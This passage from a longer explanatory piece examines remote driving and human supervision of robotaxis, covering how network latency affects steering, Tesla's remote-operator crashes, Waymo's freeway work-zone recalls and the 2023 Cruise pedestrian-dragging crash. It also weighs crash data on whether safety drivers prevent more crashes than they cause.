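Braking late costs distance once, but a driver steers continuously, and each correction depends on seeing the result of the last one.

If the car drifts half a metre to the right, the remote driver steers left and straightens up when the screen shows the car in the middle of the lane. By then, the real car is already left of the middle. The driver sees this a moment later and steers right, again for too long. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) attributes this pattern of oversteering and repeated correction to delayed visual feedback.

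A simple model shows when the weaving dies out and when it gets worse. Assume that the driver moves the car back towards the middle at a speed proportional to the error:

sideways speed = k × (distance from the middle, τ seconds ago)

Here τ is the whole delay, including the person's, and k measures how strongly the driver corrects. With k = 1 per second and no delay, the car would lose about 63% of its error in the first second. What happens with a delay depends on k multiplied by τ:

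- up to 0.37, the car returns to the middle without crossing it
- between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings from side to side, but less each time
- above 1.57, each swing is wider than the last

Suppose a driver whose own delay is 0.3 seconds makes small steering corrections, with k = 1. When they drive from inside the car, the product of k and the total delay is 0.3, and the car doesn't weave. Adding 300 ms of latency raises the product to 0.6, so the car overshoots and then settles. If the driver corrects twice as strongly at that latency, the product is 1.2 and the car weaves for much longer. With the same stronger corrections and 750 ms of latency, the product is 2.1 and the driver loses control.

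The driver can stop the weaving by steering more gently, but the car then takes longer to get back to the middle. A real car is harder to control than the one in this model, because turning the wheel changes the car's direction first and its position afterwards. Speed makes the problem worse, since the same turn of the wheel moves a faster car sideways more quickly.

### Delay that keeps changing

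People can learn to allow for a constant delay. If a car travelling at 20 km/h starts a right-angle turn 300 ms late, it comes out of the turn 1.7 metres too wide. A practised remote driver can prevent this by turning the wheel 1.7 metres early.

But if the delay varies between 100 and 500 ms, the driver might need to turn anywhere from 0.6 to 2.8 metres early. The driver can't tell how early, and a typical lane leaves less than a metre on each side of the car.

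Software can make a varying delay constant by holding back the frames that arrive early. If most frames take between 80 and 250 ms, the screen can show them all with a 250 ms delay. The picture moves smoothly and the driver can get used to the delay, but every frame is now as late as the slow ones. A frame that takes 600 ms still freezes the picture.

### What the experiments found

The 300 ms figure that Markey's office cited comes from a 2019 simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues. They had 28 people drive in several scenarios with different latencies, and measured how well the participants drove and how demanding they found it. A latency of about 300 ms was enough to make them drive worse. The participants also became less confident in remote driving as the experiment went on.

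Varying the latency did not consistently make driving worse, which is evidence against the argument that variable delay is harder to handle than constant delay. The effect may depend on how widely the delay varies, since a driver can cope with small variations by always allowing for the longest delay. A simulator also can't fully reproduce the experience of the picture freezing in real traffic, where the driver knows that someone could get hurt.

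The experiment shows that driving had already deteriorated at a latency of 300 ms. It doesn't show that 300 ms is a safe limit or that anything above it is dangerous. How much deterioration is acceptable depends on the car's speed and how much room it has.

Neumeier also took part in a study that measured mobile networks over about 5,200 km and 78 hours of driving. The researchers concluded that remote driving could work, but that network conditions varied too much for it to work all the time. A weak signal, a distant control centre or a switch to a different radio technology might affect the connection, while the car's speed and its distance from the mast did not seem to. As one remedy, they discussed a whitelist that would allow remote driving only where the network was known to be good enough.

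Those measurements are also from 2019, when 5G was new. But *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) cites later work on commercial 5G networks that still found variable delays among the slowest messages.

A faster network also can't speed up the car's steering. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared the remote driver's steering with the car's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay from the network and the steering system was usually low but reached 750 ms. The researchers attributed the steering response largely to the vehicle and considered their system safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 4.2 metres in 750 ms.

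These data cover only about four minutes from one vehicle, so the worst-case delay could be longer, but they show why network latency alone is not enough to judge a company's remote driving. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) proposes a more useful measurement, the time from the operator's movement to the vehicle's.

### Living with the delay

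The simplest remedy is to drive slowly. With the 930 ms delay above, a car needs 5.6 metres to stop from 10 mph and 25 metres from 30 mph. A low speed also gives the driver more time to understand the scene and limits the damage if they misjudge it.

A **predictive display** shows the driver where the car probably is now. The computer uses the latency and the commands already sent to estimate the car's position, then draws it over the delayed picture. This works well for the car's own movement but can't reveal a pedestrian who has stepped out since the camera took the picture.

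Another option is to leave emergency braking to the car. Its sensors and software don't have to wait for the network, so the car can stop for an obstacle the remote driver hasn't seen yet. But people often drive a car remotely because its software has misjudged the scene. If the software has mistaken a plastic bag for a rock, the driver needs to be able to override it, and the same override could also prevent the car from braking for a real rock.

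The driver can also **send a path** instead of steering. They draw a line around the obstacle, and the car follows it, correcting small errors many times a second. Latency then delays the start of the manoeuvre but doesn't make the car weave. This method is close to the remote assistance described earlier, and it requires software that can still follow a path and watch for obstacles. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) compares concepts in which the remote operator either supports the automated driving functions or replaces them.

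The 2022 study of predicted trajectories tested 11 driving tasks, one of them without delay, on a simulated 622-metre loop with six bends. It measured how long drivers took, how far they strayed from the centreline and how much they steered. Using only one of these measures could easily make a remedy for delay look more effective than it is, because a driver can stay close to the centreline despite a long delay by driving very slowly or constantly correcting the steering.

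### Tesla's remote drivers

Of the seven companies that answered Markey, only Tesla says that its staff may drive a vehicle remotely. In its letter, published in the same collection as Interiano's, Tesla calls this a last resort for a vehicle in "a compromising position". Before taking over, operators can give advice, change the car's path or move it a short distance forwards or backwards.

A Tesla operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can't drive faster than 10 mph, slightly below the 20 km/h (12 mph) limit recommended after the 5G trial. Tesla says it also limits acceleration and checks the quality of the connection before an operator takes over. It did not tell Markey whether its operators had crashed while driving remotely.

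Remote operators had crashed Tesla Robotaxis twice, and the details became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports to NHTSA, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) counts five such crashes, including two in August. The last column of the table shows how far the car would travel in 300 ms at the reported speed.

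| Date and place | What happened under remote control | Speed | Distance in 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Car would not proceed. Operator accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | 1.1 m |
| January 2026, Austin | Operator took over to help with navigation and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 m |
| May 2026, Houston | Operator was moving the car out of a dead-end road. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump | 2 mph | 27 cm |
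| August 2026, Dallas | Car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. It moved forward and touched the SUV | 0.4 mph | 5 cm |
| August 2026, Austin | Car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster. It hit the dumpster | 1 mph | 13 cm |

In the first two crashes, a Tesla employee was in the car as a safety monitor, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Having a second person on board did not prevent either collision.

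### Was latency to blame?

Latency is a poor explanation for the slowest crashes. At 0.4 mph, a car takes more than five seconds to travel a metre. An operator who could see the car getting too close to the SUV would have had time to stop it, even with a 300 ms delay. During the 750 ms delay from the 5G trial, the car would move only 13 cm.

A few centimetres could matter if the gap was barely wider than the car, but the operator had to judge them from video, which would have been hard even without a delay. A person at the wheel can lean forward, look over their shoulder or get out and check. A remote driver sees a flat picture that may leave out the area right beside the bumper, and can't feel the car first touch something lightly.

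A limited view best fits the Houston crash, since Tesla described the stump as hidden. Misjudged space is more likely in Dallas and in the Austin alley. In both cases the car had obstacles on either side, so steering away from one meant steering towards the other.

Latency could have played a larger part in the two earlier Austin crashes. At 8 or 9 mph, the car travels more than a metre in 300 ms, and a driver who sees the result of a left turn too late may turn too far. But the operator may also have chosen the wrong path or pressed the accelerator too hard. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know what the operator's screen showed at each moment, what the operator did and when the car responded.

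They would also need to know what the car's own software was doing. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) notes that Tesla reported its automated driving system as engaged in all five crashes, although a person was driving. If the system was still monitoring for obstacles, it either failed to detect them or didn't stop the operator from hitting them. If it wasn't, the cars lacked one of the best protections against a remote driver's mistakes.

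### Five crashes out of how many?

Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert writes, but this doesn't show how dangerous remote driving is. Companies file such reports only after crashes, so a takeover that freed a car without damage would not appear in them.

Electrek acknowledges that no crash rate can be calculated without the number of remote takeovers. Five crashes would mean that one takeover in ten went wrong if Tesla's operators had taken control 50 times, or one in 1,000 if they had done so 5,000 times. Electrek also points out that Tesla had only about three active cars in Houston when one of them hit the stump. A single crash is far too little to estimate how often takeovers happen, though one in so small a fleet might suggest that they are frequent.

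The crash count may also be incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a crash if the automated driving system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and the crash caused certain damage or injury. Very light contacts may therefore go unreported, as may a crash by someone who had been driving remotely for a minute with the automated system off.

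The reports can also be hard to search. Motorhead, a newsletter that is very critical of Tesla, found five remote-driving crashes among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in late November, but Tesla had marked a remote operator in the relevant field for only three of them. Finding the other two requires reading the descriptions. Motorhead found no remote-driving crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. That supports those companies' statements that they don't drive remotely, but it doesn't show that their way of freeing a stuck car is safer.

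A fair comparison would include what happens if nobody drives the car remotely. Tesla says the feature avoids waiting for first responders or its own field staff. Scraping a dumpster at 1 mph may be better than blocking an ambulance for half an hour. But on a quiet dead-end road, waiting would probably have done little harm.

### Waymo's 2 mph tool

Waymo told Markey that it avoids remote driving because of latency. Its one exception is a tool for moving a stopped vehicle from the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained employee in the United States can prompt the vehicle to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

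Fixed steering angles prevent weaving, the main problem with delayed steering, because the employee doesn't have to keep correcting the car's course. Latency still delays the command to stop, but at 2 mph, a 300 ms delay adds only 27 cm to the stopping distance. The employee still has to judge from a distance whether the path is clear, and errors in that judgment probably caused the slowest Tesla crashes.

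The Houston rescue was quite different from the situations Waymo's tool is for, although Electrek considers it almost exactly that kind of situation. Leaving a dead-end road may take several turns and a longer drive, which the tool isn't meant for. A vehicle stopped in a fast lane, by contrast, needs to move only a few metres, but another driver could hit it at any moment until it does.

### Remote driving as a service in Germany

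Germany allows remote driving as an ordinary way to operate a car. An ordinance that took effect in December 2025 lets companies apply to run cars on public roads with a remote driver and nobody in the driver's seat. The ordinance limits the cars to approved areas and begins as a five-year trial. One use is delivering rental cars, which the Berlin company Vay began doing in Las Vegas in 2024. A remote driver brings the car to the customer, who gets in and drives it.

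This job is easier in some ways than Tesla's rescues. A remote driver who has been watching since the start of the trip knows the speed, the lane and the traffic, and most of the journey is on ordinary roads. Tesla's operators connect to a car that is already in trouble and may have to free it from a tight space.

Remote driving in normal traffic means driving at normal speeds. At 50 km/h, a 300 ms latency adds 4.2 metres to the stopping distance. The connection also has to remain good for the whole trip. If it fails, a car without an automated driving system can't continue without the remote driver, so it needs some other way to stop safely.

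## Stopping safely and recognising when help is needed

Unlike a remotely driven car, a driverless taxi that loses its connection can keep driving or stop on its own. To stop safely, it has to detect that something is wrong and then choose where to stop. A bad choice can injure someone.

### Choosing where to stop

While it drives, an automated vehicle constantly compares its sensors' readings with each other, looks for late signals from its computers and tests whether the brakes and steering follow their commands. It also checks that the road and weather are still within the conditions it was designed for. If a check fails, the vehicle has three main options.

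| Fallback | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | One of several cameras is dirty | The fault gets worse on the way |
| Pull over | The vehicle can still see and steer but can't finish the trip | There may be no safe place within reach |
| Stop in the lane | The main computer has failed, or someone may be under the vehicle | Other traffic may hit it, or it may block an ambulance |

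A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over or by stopping in its lane. It may still be in danger there, because the stop only has to be less risky than driving on.

Pulling over is the hardest way for a damaged vehicle to stop. Suppose a taxi at 65 mph is two lanes from the shoulder, needs five seconds for each lane change and then brakes gently at 2 m/s². It takes about 25 seconds and 500 metres to stop, and must detect the surrounding traffic for most of that time. Braking in its own lane at 3 m/s² takes less than 10 seconds and about 140 metres. A taxi that can no longer detect traffic behind it may have to stop in its lane, so vehicles with the most serious faults tend to stop in the most dangerous places.

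A taxi stopped in its lane is mostly a nuisance on a city street, but on a freeway lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour, 125 drivers have to avoid it in the first five minutes. If a lorry swerves around the taxi and the driver behind first sees it from 60 metres away, that driver will hit it at about 45 mph, assuming they were travelling at 65 mph, reacted in one second and braked hard.

Designers therefore have good reason to limit when a vehicle can stop on a fast road, but those limits can be too strict. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes a defect that could cause its vehicles, on higher-speed roads, to slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

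A self-driving car can also stop in a place that looks safe and then be unable to leave. In April 2024, a Waymo taxi returning to its depot pulled over in a coned-off area by a freeway ramp in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that other vehicles followed it into the closure, including five more Waymos. The first taxi couldn't take the only other way out because it led onto the freeway, where Waymo then used only cars with a human driver. The company's roadside team took up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

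### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped on top of her. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

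Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had lost track of the woman. At the moment of impact she was in front of the car, but the software placed her beside it and so treated the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact. It stopped before reaching the kerb only because it detected that one of its wheels was not turning properly.

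Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable rule because it helps keep the street clear. San Francisco's fire officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking streets. But the rule depends on the car correctly identifying what it has hit.

The remote staff had almost no chance to stop the dragging once it began. If the car sped up evenly to 7.7 mph, it covered the 20 feet in about 3.5 seconds. The remote assistance request in the earlier example took about five seconds, even though the assistant had a clear question to answer. Cruise's staff would have had to work out from a sudden crash alert that a person was under the car.

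Remote assistants could have helped if the car had stayed where it was until one of them replied. Exponent found that a left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. An assistant could still have missed them, as Koopman warns, but would have had time to look again or ask someone at the scene. After contact with a person, a car should stay where it is unless there is strong evidence that moving is safe.

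Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed the software to keep them stationary after crashes of this kind. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had travelled only about five million miles without a driver, so Cruise could easily have tested for years on public roads without discovering the problem.

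### Errors that trigger no request

The Cruise car contacted its remote centre because it had detected a collision. But it did not detect its own mistake about where the woman was, which made that mistake a silent failure.

A vehicle usually asks for help when it finds no acceptable path, when its confidence in what it sees is low, when a part fails or when it has been stationary for too long. The taxi that met the school bus in Austin did stop and ask. But if the software is wrong with high confidence, none of these conditions applies and the vehicle sends no request, so more assistants and a faster network make no difference.

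A silent failure can look ordinary, as a Waymo collision on 8 May 2026 shows. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the taxi stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the taxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The taxi had recognised the officer's signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. A human driver would remember the officer and wait. There is no public evidence that the taxi requested help, and if its software classified the junction as clear, nothing would have prompted a request. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo finished updating its vehicles for this problem on 6 November.

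### Waymo's first freeway recall

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Freeways normally have no pedestrians and few junctions, but they have roadworks, and a closed lane can look like an open lane that happens to be empty.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists the incidents that led to its first freeway recall. One taxi on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven taxis in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

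Waymo says the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If it gave the other hazards too much priority, a taxi might have detected the cones and still driven between them.

A passenger's account gives the best idea of how long such an incident can last. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco when their taxi reached merging lanes at a closure. He says in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo* that the taxi sped up for roughly 20 seconds and drove at 70 mph along the closed lane, with construction lights around it and police in the distance. He posted a video on 19 May, so their taxi was probably one of the seven.

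At 70 mph, a car covers more than 600 metres in 20 seconds. Slade's taxi would have covered somewhat less while it was still speeding up, but that is a long way to drive where people may be working on foot.

Slade says nobody answered during those 20 seconds. He heard from a Waymo employee only after the taxi had left the freeway and parked on a residential street. But according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026), he also posted a video showing that a remote operator had taken over before the taxi sped up.

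"Taken over" is probably a loose description, since Waymo's assistants give advice and don't steer. Both accounts can be true if an assistant helped the taxi merge and the taxi then entered the closed lane without asking anyone. The assistant may instead have suggested a bad path. Investigators would need the messages between the taxi and the remote centre to tell which happened, and Waymo has not made them public.

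Waymo stopped its freeway service that week. It said its vehicles safely handled more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At that rate, they would have passed about 380,000 between 11 April and 18 May, and the 13 known incursions would amount to one in 29,000. But the daily figure is not limited to freeways, and if most of the zones were on city streets, the incursion rate on freeways must be higher. Twelve of the 13 incursions also happened on two days. A low average is not very reassuring when taxis running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure.

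The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise work zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the taxi if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to allow "more Remote Assistance capability" after a taxi had entered a work zone.

That last change seems to address Slade's complaint, but Waymo doesn't explain what the assistants can now do. If the taxi has to detect a work zone before it contacts them, they still can't help when it fails to detect one.

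### The November incidents

The June recall did not solve the problem. Citing Waymo's recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight of that autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents happened between 1 October and 6 November, and the other three on 9 November. On 5 November, three taxis entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

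The next day, a taxi on Interstate 280 met a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so that someone can clear the road ahead. He was confused the first time he saw this, but stayed behind the police because their intention was obvious.

Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the taxi edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Officers blocked it with their cars, and it finally stayed back with the other traffic.

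Hogan doubts that the taxi would have hit anything, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding obstacles. But people clearing debris rely on the police to keep the road empty and may not be looking out for cars. They could also step out too close to a car for it to stop.

The public evidence is thin on how long the incidents lasted and what remote staff did.

| Date and place | Taxis | Duration | Contact with remote staff |
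|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Not published | Not published |
| 18 May, Bay Area | 7 | Roughly 20 seconds of speeding up in one taxi, according to its passenger | Operator reportedly involved beforehand. No answer during the incident, according to the passenger |
| 5 November, US 101 | 3 | Not published | Not published |
| 6 November, Interstate 280 | 1 | Not published | Not published. Police had not communicated with Waymo about it |
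| 9 November, closed freeway lanes | 3 | Not published | Not published |

The police statement about Interstate 280 in Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* concerns only contact between the highway patrol and the company. The taxi may still have requested advice from an assistant. Its hesitation near the gap suggests that its software was uncertain, so this may not have been a silent failure.

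California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's vehicles from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", which led Waymo to stop freeway rides everywhere. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV had restricted Waymo before, and that the new incidents happened after Waymo's fixes for the May incidents. To lift the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the vehicles can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline.

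Waymo's closed-lane recall, filed on 19 November, covered both generations of its driving system. By the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy beyond keeping the taxis off freeways.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. It also says its vehicles have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driving and doesn't measure how safe the taxis are in a freeway work zone. The DMV was right not to wait for an injury. Waymo had identified the defect, fixed it and put the taxis back on the freeway, and they drove into closed lanes again within months.

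### Can a vehicle detect its own mistakes?

Engineers have three main ways to make silent failures less silent.

One way for the software to recognise when it needs help is to **estimate uncertainty**. A good estimate is calibrated, which means that when the software is 90% confident that objects are pedestrians, nine out of ten of them are. Neural networks are often too confident about things unlike those in their training data. To counter this, engineers can train several networks separately and run them on the same picture. If their outputs differ, the software treats the result as doubtful. But the networks can all give the same wrong answer, and running them all takes more computing power.

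Another method is to look for unfamiliar scenes. Engineers train a network to compress and then reconstruct pictures of ordinary roads. It reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately, so a large error suggests that the car has met something new.

In 2020, Stocco and colleagues tested this method in a driving simulator and predicted 77% of the software's failures, up to six seconds ahead. In a 2024 simulator study, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco found that comparing several networks worked better, detecting most failures without any false alarms.

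A few seconds' warning would let a car slow down and might give a remote assistant just enough time to reply. But the software in these experiments only had to follow a simulated road, and failure meant an obvious error, such as leaving the road. A taxi driving down the middle of a closed lane would probably not have counted as a failure.

The third approach is an **independent onboard checker**, a separate program that monitors the main software. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) developed one called a dependability cage. It calculates a safe zone around the vehicle, then checks that the zone is free of obstacles and that the vehicle is still in the conditions it was designed for. If a check fails, a remote operator can gradually take over responsibility. On a motorway, for example, the operator might slow the vehicle while it passes a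 broken-down car and then return it to full automation.

The researchers tried their method in a laboratory and on a test track, using parcel delivery as the example. Because they had prepared the scenarios, the tests can show whether the handover works but not how many unexpected failures the checker would catch in traffic. The method also assumes a fast network with low latency, but the earlier measurements of mobile networks suggest that this is not always available.

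In the Cruise crash, the checker might have kept the car still by requiring the space around and under it to be clear before it moved, provided the checker's sensors could detect the woman.

It would be much less useful in a closed freeway lane. The lane is often empty, so a check for obstacles finds nothing wrong. Cones are common enough that a detector for unfamiliar scenes may not flag them either. If the taxi recognised the cones but prioritised avoiding something else, better uncertainty estimates wouldn't help, because the software had already identified the cones.

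A simpler rule might work better. The checker could slow the taxi and call an assistant whenever the taxi crosses a line of cones, whatever the main software's confidence level. This would cause false alarms where workers have placed cones to guide traffic across the painted lines. The rule would also fail if the checker used the same faulty cone detection as the main software.

### Watching freeway trips continuously

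A person can recognise a closed lane at a glance. Slade saw the construction signs and police and feared what the taxi would do, but had no controls.

If a remote employee had been watching the taxi's video all along, and had needed three seconds to recognise the mistake and another two to make the taxi slow down, it would have travelled about 160 metres at 70 mph before slowing. It would not have driven the remaining 470 metres at full speed. A five-second response would have been too late to help the woman under the Cruise car, or a child stepping out between parked cars.

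This is a good argument for having a person watch continuously where mistakes unfold over many seconds. Some countries already expect a form of this supervision. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a 2021 German law as requiring a technical supervisor to monitor a driverless vehicle continuously. The supervisor can stop the vehicle or authorise particular manoeuvres.

Keeping the watcher alert would be difficult. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its taxis are on freeways at a time, so this estimate assumes an average of 200, day and night. They would have driven for 192,000 hours from 1 October to 9 November, when there were 11 known incidents. Someone who watched one taxi at a time would see an incident about every 17,000 hours, or once in nine years of full-time work, and their attention would fade long before then.

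Watching is also expensive. Two hundred people would have to be on duty at all times, compared with the roughly 70 assistants who supported Waymo's whole fleet in February. At 40 hours a week each, that would take 840 employees before holidays and breaks. If each person watched ten taxis, the cost would fall, but they could easily miss a 20-second mistake.

Waymo could instead have an onboard checker call an assistant when a taxi's behaviour looks suspicious. If the checker raised one false alarm per taxi every 10,000 seconds (about three hours), 200 taxis would produce one every 50 seconds. One assistant could handle these at 30 seconds each, but Waymo would need two to keep queues short. In those 40 days, the assistants would see about 69,000 false alarms and at most 11 real ones, so they would soon expect every alarm to be false.

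Monitoring the roadworks may be more practical than monitoring the taxis. The closures in Phoenix were planned, so Waymo could have blocked those ramps in its maps beforehand. It could also respond faster after the first taxi enters a closed lane. Across 19 April, 18 May, 5 November and 9 November, 18 taxis entered closed lanes. If each day's incidents happened at a single closure, and somebody had noticed the first taxi and kept the others away, 14 of the 18 would not have gone in. There would have been time to do this if the taxis arrived several minutes apart, but not if they followed each other closely, and Waymo hasn't published the times.

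For now, Waymo tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel to supervise the car. They have no network delay and can steer or brake themselves, so they have plenty of time to correct a mistake that unfolds over 20 seconds. They can also get bored, but supervising a few test cars for a limited period is far easier to organise than supervising a whole fleet for years.

Having a specialist at the wheel also makes the results harder to interpret. If the specialist brakes as the car approaches a line of cones, nobody sees whether the car would have stopped by itself. Waymo will have to work that out from the car's logs or in simulation, because the DMV wants evidence of what the vehicle does without a driver.

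## What crash records show about supervision

Crash records contain failures of supervision, such as the Tempe crash, but few of its successes, because there is no crash to report when a specialist brakes in time. To find out whether supervisors prevent more crashes than they cause, researchers need to know how often the same vehicles would crash without them.

### The missing comparison

The best test would be to randomly assign safety drivers to half of a group of identical cars running the same software on the same streets at the same hours. No published study appears to have done this.

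Suppose the driverless cars have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, about Waymo's recent rate, and safety drivers would halve that rate. Each group would have to drive roughly 67 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting minor collisions would require much less driving because they are more common. At ten per million miles, about 5 million miles per group would be enough. At an average of 25 mph, that would take 100 safety drivers a year, which a large company could afford.

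An easier option is to compare crashes in the same city before and after the safety drivers leave. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon remove them from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. The streets stay the same, but Waymo removes safety drivers only once it is satisfied with the software, so the later cars should be better regardless of supervision.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes an early analysis by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims, which separated miles with safety drivers from miles without them. The driverless cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. But the driverless cars had covered only 3.8 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design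 Domain Shift* (2026), so their rate represents about three claims, too few to show what difference a safety driver makes.

### When supervision helps on balance

Without a direct comparison, a simple inequality at least shows which numbers matter. Supervision prevents more crashes than it causes if

f × r > i × c

where, for the same distance driven,

- f is the number of failures that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in
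- r is the chance that the supervisor rescues the vehicle in time
- i is the number of times the supervisor intervenes, for good or bad reasons
- c is the chance that an intervention causes a crash that would not otherwise have happened

The table works through two invented systems, with all counts per million miles.

| | Unreliable system | Reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that would end in a crash (f) | 100 | 0.5 |
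| Chance of a timely rescue (r) | 80% | 50% |
| **Crashes prevented** | **80** | **0.25** |
| Interventions (i) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an intervention causes a crash (c) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| **Crashes caused** | **5** | **0.5** |
| Net effect of supervision | 75 fewer crashes | 0.25 more crashes |

The reliable system fails 200 times less often than the other one, but its supervisor intervenes only 10 times less often. People take over when something looks wrong, and a car can look wrong while doing the right thing. The reliable system's supervisor is also more likely to miss a real failure, because they have waited so long for one.

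These numbers don't show that supervising a reliable system is harmful. If its supervisor intervened only once every 2,000 miles, supervision would prevent as many crashes as it caused, and with fewer interventions it would prevent more. The test also counts every crash equally, even though saving a pedestrian's life far outweighs causing two scraped bumpers. A serious version would weight each crash by its severity.

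### Replaying the safety drivers' interventions

Waymo has published enough data to apply the test to a real fleet. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. Whenever a safety driver took over, the researchers simulated what would have happened if the software had kept driving.

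Each simulation started from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the takeover. The researchers ran the software version the car had been using and checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they used a model of human behaviour to estimate how the other person would have braked or swerved. If the two still touched, the researchers counted a contact and estimated its severity.

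The supervised cars had 19 real contacts with vehicles, people or objects. The simulations produced another 27 that the safety drivers had avoided. By this estimate, the drivers prevented 27 of 46 contacts and cut the rate from 7.5 to 3.1 per million miles. None of the real or simulated contacts was likely to cause a severe or life-threatening injury, but the simulated ones included some of the most serious.

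In one case, a car was driving the wrong way in the Waymo vehicle's lane late at night. In simulation, the software braked to a complete stop, but the other car still hit the Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. In four other cases, someone tried to pass on the right while the Waymo vehicle was slowing for a right turn. The safety driver took over each time, but in simulation the software turned into the other car's path. The safety drivers seem to have prevented these crashes by anticipating another driver's mistake, which a person can sometimes do seconds ahead, rather than by reacting quickly.

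Such rescues made up less than 0.1% of all takeovers. In the rest, the simulated software avoided contact by itself. That share implies at least 27,000 takeovers, or about one every 225 miles, although many had nothing to do with safety.

Supervision passes the test even with that many interventions. If interventions had caused all 19 real contacts, the safety drivers would still have prevented more contacts than they caused. They must have caused far fewer than 19, because in most of these contacts another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, often while the Waymo car was waiting or slowing for traffic. At most one takeover in 1,400 can have caused a contact.

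The simulated half of the evidence is the weaker half. Waymo wrote both the driving software and the model of how other people react, and the model produces only one response to each situation. A real driver might have braked sooner and avoided the contact. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". The simulations do support using safety drivers with the 2019 software, but safety drivers have less to prevent when a system fails less often.

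### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

Chen and Shladover made the closest public comparison of crash rates. They collected reports on automated cars with and without safety drivers in San Francisco, excluding freeways, and compared them with Uber trips there. The table combines two sets of figures for Cruise's driverless cars. The last column is a 95% range calculated from crash counts alone.

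| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 14.9–16.2 |
| Automated, with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 13–19 |
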